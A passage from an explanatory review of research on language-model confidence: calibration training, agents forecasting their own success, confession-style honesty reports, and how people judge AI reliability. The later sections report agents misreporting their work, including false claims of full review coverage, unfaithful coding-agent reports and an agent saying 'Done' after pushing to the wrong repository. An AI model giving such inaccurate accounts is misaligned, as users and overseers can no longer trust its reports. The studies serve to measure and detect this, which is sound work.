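Calibration improved every time. Accuracy was usually a little lower than after training for correctness alone, and it was 7 points lower in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Lee and Lee also tested. So training for calibration may reduce accuracy somewhat in practice, although the formula rewards both.

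Training can lower a model's ECE by reducing its confidence on every answer, which recalibration could do without any training, or by making the model better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Qwen2.5-7B's improvement was of the first kind. Its ECE fell from 0.54 to 0.22, but its AUROC was 0.58 both before and after training. Its final Brier score was 0.25, the same as a constant forecast of 54.8% would have scored.

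When Lee and Lee instead trained this model on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several documents, the result was even closer to Signal A from the first section. The ECE on familiar questions was only 0.07, but the AUROC was 0.57, and the Brier score was again no better than if the model had given every answer the same confidence.

Qwen3-8B improved in both ways. In all three papers, its AUROC was 0.06 to 0.10 higher after training with Damani's reward than after training with a reward for correctness alone. Recalibration that keeps the order of the answers could not have produced this difference. The model's AUROC before training differed between papers (0.51, 0.64 and 0.72), presumably because they used different prompts and test sets, so comparisons between papers mean little.

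Lee and Lee's own method, RL-ARC, is meant to make a model's confidence in its answer reflect its confidence in the reasoning behind it. The model gives one confidence for its reasoning, r, and another for its answer, q. The reward is Damani's minus a penalty, which is a multiple of (q − r)² when the answer is right and a multiple of r² when it is wrong. The first penalty discourages high confidence in an answer when confidence in the reasoning is low. The second discourages confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer.

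On familiar maths, this gave Qwen3-8B an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.76 under Damani's reward, and barely changed its ECE (0.15 instead of 0.16). Qwen2.5-7B improved little in ranking, with an AUROC of 0.60, but its ECE fell to 0.18. Both models' accuracy was within half a point of what they reached when trained for correctness alone.

Some of the improvement in calibration may just be lower confidence, because the extra penalties reward understatement. If both penalties have the same weight w, the best q is p / (1 + w × p(1 − p)) instead of p. With w = 1, for example, a model with a 50% chance of being right does best by stating 40%. Lee and Lee's tests of the separate parts also suggest this. On unfamiliar questions, adding only the penalty for wrong answers lowered Qwen2.5-7B's ECE from 0.20 to 0.15, while its AUROC went from 0.54 to 0.53.

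### Why written confidence stays bunched

If a model nearly always writes "95%", its replies give training few different confidence levels to learn from. Wang and colleagues sampled ten replies per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 50%, and even the wrong answers had confidence levels clustered near the top of the scale.

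Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model actually writes. Wang and colleagues show that the push toward or away from a confidence value i is

πᵢ × (uᵢ − J)

where πᵢ is the probability of writing that value, uᵢ its expected reward, and J the average reward. A value that would score very well gets almost no push if the model hardly ever writes it. If "30%" has a 1% chance of appearing, only about one group of eight replies in 13 will contain it.

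After training with Damani's reward, Qwen3-8B's confidence still fell too little on harder problems. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues also say that this training fails to improve ranking, and they show a flat AUROC curve from the training run. But in their final tests, AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.82 on maths, so the claim does not hold in general.

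Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of ordinary supervised training before the reinforcement learning. It has four steps:

1. Sample 50 replies to each question and mark them.
2. Give each reply a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the reply's own result (100% or 0%). If 30 of the 50 are right, the right ones get 80% and the wrong ones 30%, which still averages 60%.
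3. Select equal numbers of replies for each target value, because otherwise 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 100%.
4. Train the model to write these confidences after all the selected replies, but to imitate the reasoning and answers only of the right ones.

The researchers then applied five different reinforcement-learning methods, with and without this first stage. On maths, the first stage raised AUROC by 0.04 to 0.11 and lowered ECE with every method. With Damani's reward, it raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86, lowered ECE from 0.14 to 0.09, and raised accuracy by about 2 points. It also raised AUROC from 0.74 to 0.80 when the model could write only "low", "medium" or "high" instead of a percentage.

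Fan and colleagues avoid written numbers altogether. In their method, CREDO, the model ends its reply with one of two reserved tokens, which stand for high and low confidence. The signal is the probability of the "high" token as a share of the two, much like P(True), except that the developer trains it. This has two advantages over a written number:

- The signal doesn't depend on chance. A model that writes 70% half the time and 90% the other half has an expected Brier score 0.01 worse than one that always writes 80%.
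- The signal is differentiable, meaning that the training can calculate how a small change in each weight would change the confidence. Every reply then shows how far to move the confidence and in which direction. With a written number, the training only learns how well the sampled number scored.

CREDO's target also mixes the reply's own result with the success rate of the group of replies to the same question. This makes training less noisy but pulls the confidence toward the question's average. For example, if the model solves a question half the time and a particular reply has a 90% chance of being right, the best confidence under this target is 72.5%, using the paper's settings and eight replies per question. When training the answers, CREDO also gives more weight to replies whose result was furthest from the model's confidence.

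In tests with Qwen3-8B, CREDO did better than Damani's reward at both calibration and ranking:

| Tasks | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Correctness only | 70.6% | 0.199 | 0.775 | 0.204 |
| Maths | Damani's reward | 68.2% | 0.159 | 0.831 | 0.171 |
| Maths | CREDO | 75.2% | 0.103 | 0.933 | 0.086 |
| Code | Correctness only | 58.1% | 0.182 | 0.753 | 0.205 |
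| Code | Damani's reward | 55.3% | 0.075 | 0.815 | 0.146 |
| Code | CREDO | 60.0% | 0.064 | 0.850 | 0.127 |

The finer scale also gives a developer more choice about where to set the threshold for accepting answers. On maths, CREDO allowed 372 distinct thresholds, compared with 15 for the confidence numbers written by the model trained with Damani's reward.

### How much of the signal is there before training

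Some of CREDO's advantage comes from how the confidence is read, not from the training. Fan and colleagues took the models that write their confidence as a number and, instead of using the digit each model wrote, averaged all the digits it could have written, weighted by their probabilities. On maths, this raised AUROC from 0.644 to 0.765 for the untrained model and from 0.775 to 0.864 for the model trained only for correctness. The 0.864 is better than the AUROC of the written confidence from the model trained with Damani's reward. ECE for the model trained only for correctness hardly changed, from 0.199 to 0.192, so these averaged values would still need recalibrating.

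A small added classifier did better still. In one training run, the researchers attached it to a model already trained for correctness and trained it, much like a probe, to predict whether each answer was right. On maths, it reached an AUROC of 0.902 and an ECE of 0.106, compared with 0.933 and 0.094 for CREDO in a run with the same random seed. On code, its AUROC was 0.832, compared with 0.869 for CREDO. Developers with access to the model's activations therefore seem able to get most of the benefit without training the model itself to report confidence.

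Guo, Gu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by looking inside a model in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (April 2026). They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual questions with the same reward as Damani and colleagues, which is 2q − q² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. Average confidence fell from 86.9% to 40.3%, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score improved from 0.504 to 0.166.

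Much of that gain is of the first kind, since confidence fell by more than half. But a constant forecast of 35.8% would score 0.230, so the trained model must also separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent. Its confidence also tracked question difficulty better, as the correlation between its confidence and how often it answered the same question correctly rose from 0.18 to 0.52. The researchers don't give an AUROC for the written confidence in these comparisons.

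The ECE figures are less dependable. The paper reports an ECE of 0.383 before training. That can't be right if average confidence was 86.9% and accuracy was 34.5%, because ECE is always at least as large as the gap between the two, which is 0.52 here. The reported ECE after training ranges from 0.036 to 0.133, depending on the evaluation.

Guo, Gu and colleagues also compared training with temperature scaling, which left 69% of the wrong answers with confidence above 50%, compared with 3% after training. They conclude that rescaling can't explain the gain. But the comparison favors training, because a higher temperature mainly pulls confidence toward the middle of the scale, and only about a quarter of the model's answers matched the reference answers exactly. Histogram binning would have been a fairer comparison, since it could have mapped a confidence of 90% to 25%.

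To test whether the signal was already there, they compared the model before and after training. Its next-token probabilities changed mainly at the confidence digit and hardly at all during the reasoning. The activations at that digit also kept almost the same geometry in every layer. This suggests that training improved how the model turns an existing signal into a number, but doesn't prove it. Fan and colleagues provide more direct evidence, since they got a better ranking from the untrained model just by reading its digits differently.

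A second experiment in the same paper shows how easily more frequent warnings can be mistaken for more accurate ones. The researchers trained the model to write an uncertainty marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. Judging by the reported averages, training raised the share of wrong answers with the marker from about 46% to 82%, but it also raised the share of right answers with the marker from 3% to 36%. The marker's AUROC, when it is treated as a binary signal, rose only from about 0.71 to 0.73. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, perhaps partly because the trained model almost always gave its final answer in the required format, while the original did so only 59% of the time.

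### Unfamiliar tasks

Developers can't train on every question that users will ask, so gains that disappear on new tasks are much less useful. Lee and Lee trained on maths and then tested on factual questions and other kinds of reasoning, as did Wang and colleagues. Fan and colleagues trained on code and tested on maths, and also did the reverse.

| Model and test | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
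|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Lee and Lee | Correctness only | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| | Damani's reward | 46.0% | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| | RL-ARC | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, Lee and Lee | Correctness only | 47.2% | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| | Damani's reward | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| | RL-ARC | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-8B, Wang and colleagues | Correctness only | 43.9% | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
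| | Damani's reward | 44.0% | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| | CalibSFT, then Damani's reward | 45.7% | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-8B, code to maths, Fan and colleagues | Correctness only | 56.4% | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| | Damani's reward | 51.5% | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| | CREDO | 56.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.14 |

Accuracy is near 50% throughout, so a constant forecast equal to each model's accuracy would get a Brier score of about 0.25. Damani's reward did worse than that in the first three cases, and the newer methods beat it only narrowly or not at all. The comparison favours the constant forecast, because nobody can know a model's accuracy on a new task without marking some answers first. Still, confidence training on maths makes a model much less overconfident about factual questions but doesn't much improve how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

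Ranking carried over much better from code to maths, perhaps because both require long chains of reasoning. From maths to code, CREDO's expected calibration error was 0.138, compared with 0.228 for Damani's reward and 0.315 for a reward based on correctness alone.

The results for CalibSFT without subsequent reinforcement learning show why such training shouldn't be judged by ECE alone. On the unfamiliar tasks, CalibSFT cut Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.47 to 0.25, meaning that the model's confidence matched its accuracy more closely on average. But it also lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61, which made the confidence less useful for finding mistakes.

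A separate predictor is no more reliable on unfamiliar questions. Lee and Lee trained one on graded maths answers from the models trained only for correctness. On familiar maths, it matched or beat RL-ARC at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.72 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. On the unfamiliar questions, these fell to 0.51 and 0.57.

All of these results come from models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, so they are weak evidence of how much frontier models would gain, though Fan and colleagues found that CREDO's lead in calibration grew between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. The training also relies on answers that a program can mark, such as maths, code and short factual answers. That excludes much of what people ask a chatbot for, such as advice or a summary.

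## Predicting success on long tasks

An agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code on its own to produce a finished piece of work instead of a single answer. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to make search results on OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, include an identifier from Project Runeberg. The agent added the identifier to the list of fields that a search fetches. A reviewer running on the same model noted that other identifiers worked the same way and gave the change an 85% chance of being correct, but the patch failed.

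A forecast for work like this covers many steps. If a task takes 20 steps and each has a 99% chance of going right, the whole task succeeds 82% of the time. At 98% per step, it succeeds 67% of the time. An error of one point in judging a step thus becomes an error of 15 points for the task. (This assumes that steps fail independently and that the agent never repairs a mistake, which is too pessimistic for an agent that tests its own work.)

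Long tasks also take more work to check. A trivia answer takes a minute to look up, but the coding tasks that Kaddour and colleagues used require changes to 107 lines in about four files on average. A user can ask for a forecast before the work to help decide whether to hand over the task, during the work to help decide whether to stop the agent, or afterwards to help decide whether to accept the result.

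### Forecasts before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems, and gave them to agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Separate sessions of the same model, with read-only access to the code, estimated the agent's chance of success both before and after it worked on the task. This extends the P(IK) idea from single questions to whole tasks. Before the agent started, the sessions saw only the task and the repository. After it finished, they also saw the patch, and some were told to look for bugs before giving a number.

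| Model and share of tasks solved | Forecast | Average | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before | 70% | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| | After | 73% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 61% | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| | After | 77% | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 62% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
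| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before | 64% | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| | After | 61% | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 47% | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Every average forecast is far too high. Using the model's overall success rate as the forecast for every task would have given a Brier score of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, better than any score in the table. Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed attempts were 70% or higher, so a user who accepted every attempt with a forecast of at least 70% would accept most of the failures.

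Reviewers gained no obvious benefit from seeing the finished patch. Forecasts made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than their reviews did. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws a reviewer's attention away from how hard the task is. But the difference was not significant for any single model. Claude's 95% intervals, for example, run from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it. The researchers find it suggestive that the difference had the same direction for all three models, but three independent comparisons would agree by chance one time in four.

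To test forecasts during the work, the researchers showed forecasters the record of the agent's steps at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through. Average confidence fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. It fell for successes and failures alike, and the averages for the two groups stayed within about five points of each other. Claude's confidence dropped a little more on successes (46 points) than on failures (38), and its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52. Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, while GPT's stayed near 0.53. A developer who stopped Claude's attempts whenever confidence fell sharply would have been at least as likely to stop an attempt that was going to succeed as one that was going to fail.

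Claude estimated a 17% chance of success, 10 points below its true success rate, but reviewers running on the same model estimated 61% for the finished patches. The reviewers had not seen the false starts that led to the patches, which may be why their estimates were so much higher.

### What looking for bugs adds

On the OpenLibrary patch, a reviewer told to find problems noticed that the code assembling each search result would omit the new field even if the search fetched it. It gave the patch a 25% chance of success, while the ordinary reviewer gave it 85%.

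This instruction lowered ECE for all three models but roughly doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52. GPT's ECE improved only because its forecasts fell almost uniformly, by 12 points on failed patches and 11 on successful ones, and its AUROC did not improve. Recalibrating the forecasts from ordinary reviews with Platt scaling lowered GPT's ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting reviews. But with an AUROC of 0.58, the recalibrated forecasts would still be little help in choosing which patches to check.

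The other two models' forecasts may have become better at separating failures from successes, which recalibration can't achieve. Gemini's forecasts fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. Neither difference is significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09), and Gemini had only 22 successes, so this needs a larger test. A bug-hunting review is still reasonable to try, because a named flaw gives the user something to check even when the forecast is poor.

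Agreement among the three models did not make their predictions reliable. Before attempting the tasks, all three made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of them, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the models reviewed the work for bugs, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct. Favouritism toward a model's own work doesn't explain the optimism. In a check on 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own.

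### Whether models act on their own forecasts

A forecast made before the work is useful only if someone, possibly the model itself, acts on it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, used paid contracts to test whether models act on their own forecasts. In a simpler experiment beforehand, models forecast their success on 1,140 short Python problems. All the models overestimated their success, but most were better than chance at ranking the problems by how likely they were to solve them. Stronger Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but the researchers found no such trend in the GPT and Llama families.

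In the contract experiment, a model received nine offers in a row. For each offer it accepted, it earned $1 if it wrote a correct program and lost $1 if it wrote a wrong one. The model stated its chance of success, accepted or declined, and learned the result if it had accepted. The researchers chose the problems so that half were within its ability. Accepting every offer would therefore have earned nothing on average, while accepting only the problems it could solve would have earned an average of 50 cents per offer received.

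The models' decisions closely followed their own forecasts. For each model at each running balance, Barkan and colleagues found the confidence threshold that best separated accepted offers from declined ones, and these thresholds reproduced nearly all the decisions. With equal stakes, a contractor who cares only about average profit accepts any offer with a chance of success above 50%. The models required higher confidence than that, a pattern economists call risk aversion. For example, a threshold of 80% at a balance of zero means that losing a dollar counts four times as much as winning one, since 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4.

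This is weaker evidence of rational choice than it appears. Each model wrote its forecast and then its decision in the same reply, so it may have based the decision on the number it had just written. The prompt also told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about, which could explain their caution. When Kumaran and colleagues set the threshold themselves, as described earlier, the models they tested applied it inaccurately.

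Experience helped some models. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. Its AUROC had not improved, but it could already distinguish to some extent between contracts it would complete and contracts it would fail, and it began to profit from this once it became more selective. GPT-4.1 had the same kinds of failure, but its forecasts stayed almost as high and it earned roughly nothing. Even after eight contracts, every model's average forecast was above 50%. Success on real work would probably be harder to predict, because for most of the models the researchers used only problems that all of them had solved or all had failed.

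In a third experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude models or settings attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of software problems, and forecast whether they would succeed after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, which at first improved their ranking of tasks by likelihood of success, and then rose slowly on the others, which worsened it. Only four of the ten ranked the tasks significantly better after submitting their work than after their first step. The models that reasoned at length were no better at this than those that didn't.

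Confidence rose during the work in Barkan and colleagues' study but fell in Kaddour and colleagues'. Barkan and colleagues interrupted the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues' forecasters read the record of another session. An agent may well be more confident about its own half-finished work than a reader of its log would be, but the tasks and models also differed, so the cause is unclear. In both studies, forecasts often did not improve with more information about the work.

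### Judging the task and judging the attempt

An agent can fail because the task is beyond it or because this particular attempt went wrong. A forecast made before the work can detect only the first kind of failure. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), the newest comparison, measures how well models detect each kind on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. The study tested GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, and two models small enough for a personal computer, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, a further-trained version of Qwen. Each model forecast its success from the task description alone and then attempted each task 32 times, which gives a much better estimate of its true chance of success than a single attempt would.

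| Model | Solved, TBLite (100 tasks) | Overestimate | Solved, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 62.3% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 31.5% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 21.6% | 41 points |

GLM-5.2 is much less overconfident, mainly because it is much better at the tasks. Adding the columns gives an average forecast on TBLite of about 86% for GLM-5.2 and 80% for Qwen, a gap of 6 points, while their success rates were 31 points apart. Both models forecast an 88% chance of success on one task, setting up a server connection with token authentication, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen in none. GLM-5.2's Brier score on TBLite was 0.21, the best of the three models but slightly worse than if it had always forecast its average success rate. Suvarna and colleagues don't report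 an AUROC, so it is unclear how well any of the models ranked the tasks.

The researchers had each model score the records of 32 attempts by Qwen at the same task and pick the best. On TBLite, a random pick succeeded 42.0% of the time, and a perfect judge would have reached 85.0%. Qwen's picks succeeded 54.2% of the time and GLM-5.2's succeeded 64.6% of the time, so here too a more capable model judged Qwen's work better than Qwen did. On one task that Qwen solved only once in 32 tries, it scored 31 of the attempts as successes, although its forecast beforehand had been a reasonable 18%.

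Training improves the two abilities unequally. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to state its confidence at every step of simulated household tasks. The reward used the Brier penalty from the previous section, but compared each step's confidence with the outcome of the whole attempt. ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the version of the reward. From the first step, the trained agent's confidence predicted which tasks it would fail. It was much less useful for telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which is what a user needs to do after deciding to go ahead.

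Hathidara also shows that an AUROC for long tasks can easily mislead. In recorded attempts at three kinds of task, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the model's output reached AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, compared with 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85 for the trained confidence. If failed attempts run longer than successful ones, most late steps come from failures, so any signal that declines over time will appear to predict failure. A fair test compares attempts at the same step number.

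### Reports of shortcuts and unmet instructions

An agent can also tell its user what it did and what it left undone. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method for training models to write such reports. After the main answer, a system message prompts the model to write a separate report that lists the instructions the answer should have satisfied, whether it satisfied each one, and any doubts. A second model scores this report only for honesty, and the score never affects the reward for the main answer, so admitting a shortcut does not lower that reward.

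In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a word count after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, it marked the length instruction as unmet and wrote that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, it broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. From OpenAI's wording, this seems to be a share of all answers, not just those that broke an instruction. If the model broke an instruction in a fifth of its answers, for example, it failed to confess in 22% of those cases. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and says that almost all the failures to confess came from confusion, for example because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed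 its mistake.

The main difference between a confession and a probability of success is that a confession covers only the errors the model can identify, while a good probability also has to allow for the ones it can't. The agent that wrote the OpenLibrary patch presumably believed that one line was enough, so it might honestly have reported no problems, and the patch would still have failed. An agent can also confess to skipping a required check and still have the right result. A confession isn't a number, so a user can't recalibrate it or weigh it against the time and money a check would take. Its advantage is that someone can compare its specific statements about what the agent did with the record.

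OpenAI's method trains the same weights that produce the main answer, so it could in theory affect the model's other work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by confining honest reporting to a removable add-on that is switched off while the model does its main task.

Agents are much less candid in ordinary final reports than in separate confessions. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol and Grok-4.6, to review collections of files, for instance in a security audit, and to describe the scope of their review. A file counted as covered if the agent saw at least one line found only in that file. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent failed to cover at least one file. It admitted the gap in 19.6% of these incomplete runs, did not mention it in 27.5%, and claimed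 a full review in 52.8%.

In total, 409 runs included a false claim of a full review, while 366 runs did cover every file. Even if all 366 also included a claim of a full review, more than half of such claims would be false. The runs with false claims missed 58% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for runs that covered every file. Runs with an admitted gap missed 77%. An admitted gap is therefore a good reason to check a review, but reviews without one need checking too.

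These rates come from only five review tasks, which the researchers made demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The researchers also did not test confessions, which are separate reports rewarded only for honesty.

Agents seem to judge their own success better when they can see the result of their work. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of robot manipulation, an agent running on OpenAI's Astra succeeded in 55 of 75 attempts and claimed success in 54 of those. It also claimed success in 3 of its 20 failures, so 54 of its 57 claims were true. For one of two agents running on Claude Opus, 36 of 49 claims were true. False claims of success were much more common on AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that agents claimed success in 75.8% of their failures there, counting only agent designs that explicitly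 signal completion.

False claims are also common in everyday use. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents. Among a separate set of claims that agents withdrew when challenged, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the result to the wrong repository. Sorting out such a problem took a median of three further messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of the agent's time, not counting the user's own reading and testing.

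Because these claims concern recorded events, another model can check them. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report together with the record of the work behind it. When they only asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they had it go through each claim and the known types of misreporting, it caught 87%, and 91% of its flags were correct. The method needs the full record of the agent's commands and their output, so a user who receives only the finished work and a summary can't use it.

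## What people believe about an AI answer's reliability

Users who see only an answer have to judge it by how it reads, how quickly it came and what they already think of the system. Most of the ChatGPT users in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) said they could generally tell when it was accurate, especially on subjects they knew. One said they could sometimes recognise an error because it was "a weird way to say it". Odd wording doesn't help users find errors in answers that sound natural. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators became worse at recognising chatbots' errors as the answers became more fluent and plausible.

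### Speed and reputation

People also infer how confident a machine is from its behaviour, and they tend to attribute more confidence to a machine than to a person. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) tested this in seven experiments with 506 people in total. In the first, participants watched an agent choose which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, then rated the agent's confidence from 0 to 100. The screen described the agent as another person in half of the trials and as a robot in the other half, but the same statistical model of an earlier participant's behaviour generated the choices of both.

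Later experiments changed the behaviour, the label or the task. The table gives the average confidence that participants saw in each agent.

| What the agent did | "Another person" | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Found the pattern, with human-like timing | 45.7 | 54.2 ("robot") |
| Found the pattern, with fast and even timing | 52.1 | 64.2 ("robot") |
| The same, with no picture of the agent | 48.0 | 56.8 ("computer algorithm") |
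| Chose the country with the larger or smaller population | 59.1 | 63.2 ("computer algorithm") |
| Named the emotion on a face | 70.3 | 69.9 ("computer algorithm") |

In the first experiment, participants also rated faster choices as more confident, apparently by about 10 points per second. This makes sense for people, who usually hesitate when unsure. A chatbot's speed is a worse guide because it also depends on the servers and on how long the model reasons before answering. Participants also picked up useful cues, rating right choices at 55 on average and wrong ones at 45.

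The extra confidence that people saw in machines seems to come partly from reputation. In the last experiment, participants first watched two algorithms over 44 choices and learned after each one whether it was correct. One algorithm was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. The researchers then set both to 65% accuracy and stopped showing the results. Participants still saw slightly more confidence in the algorithm with the better record, at 58.9 compared with 55.1. Beliefs about computers that people have held for years may have a larger effect. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) found that people see AI as driven by reason and humans as driven by emotion, which fits the lack of a clear overall difference when the task was to recognise emotions.

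HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* presents these results as findings about chatbots, but none of the machines was a language model. Their choices came from records of human participants or from a small neural network that classified images. The ratings also measured how sure the agent seemed, and an observer can think someone is both sure and wrong. Participants did rate the machine as more trustworthy than a person in every comparison except the emotion task, and in one experiment they were more willing to change their own choices on its advice. Labels can have a similar effect on professionals. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* reports that more than 1,300 Greek teachers were more likely to accept an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI system had given it.

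### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

To find out how much of a language model's own confidence reaches its readers, Steyvers and colleagues compared the two directly. They computed the model's confidence from its token probabilities, which readers never saw. The readers saw the question, the answer and an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Two differences summarise the comparison:

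calibration gap = ECE(readers) − ECE(model)

discrimination gap = AUROC(model) − AUROC(readers)

The calibration gap is how much further readers' estimates are from the observed accuracy than the model's confidence is. The discrimination gap is how much worse readers' estimates are than the model's confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. If readers are consistently too trusting, lowering all their estimates would narrow only the calibration gap.

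In the main experiments, 301 people each judged 40 answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered short trivia questions. All three models are now old. The 122 people in the first experiment saw default explanations, which the model wrote when simply asked to explain its answer. The "matched wording" rows in the table come from a later analysis, described below.

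| Answers from | Whose confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | The model's | 0.104 | 0.751 |
| | Readers', default explanations | 0.264 | 0.589 |
| | Readers', matched wording | 0.150 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | The model's | 0.154 | 0.746 |
| | Readers', default explanations | 0.291 | 0.602 |
| | Readers', matched wording | 0.225 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | The model's | 0.141 | 0.781 |
| | Readers', default explanations | 0.165 | 0.593 |
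| | Readers', matched wording | 0.111 | 0.689 |

With default explanations, the discrimination gap was between 0.14 and 0.19 for all three models. Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, although the models' probabilities distinguished them fairly well.

The calibration gap was 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM 2, mainly because readers believed the models were more accurate than they were. The gap was only 0.02 for GPT-4o mini, but this makes readers look better calibrated than they were, because the model was underconfident on these questions while its readers were often overconfident. When the measure counts only overconfidence, the model scored 0.008 and its readers 0.084.

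The choice of questions may explain some of the readers' overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues wanted to cover the full range of model confidence, so they included many more low-confidence answers than a user would normally see. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of the original 5,000 trivia questions correctly but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. A reader who knew the model's usual accuracy would still have overestimated its accuracy in the experiment by 22 percentage points. The choice of questions matters less for the discrimination gap, because readers could have ranked the answers well even if they expected too many to be right.

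The way the researchers obtained the explanations probably also made the readers' task harder. They gave the model its own answer and asked it to explain that choice, which encourages it to argue for the answer even if its probabilities show doubt. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that a model tends to do this anyway once it has committed to an answer. They also suggest that training on human preferences leads models to write detailed, convincing explanations because people like them. Readers might learn more from a model that is free to hedge or change its answer.

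Most participants also knew too little about the subjects to judge the explanations on their merits. With GPT-3.5, people who expected to get more than half of a topic's questions right did only slightly better than the others (AUROC 0.600 versus 0.579), a difference that could easily be chance. Experts might do much better, but the study didn't recruit any.

### Longer explanations and more honest wording

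In a second experiment with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the stated confidence and the length of the explanations. Each response began with a version of "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and included the answer with a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The responses without an explanation had about nine.

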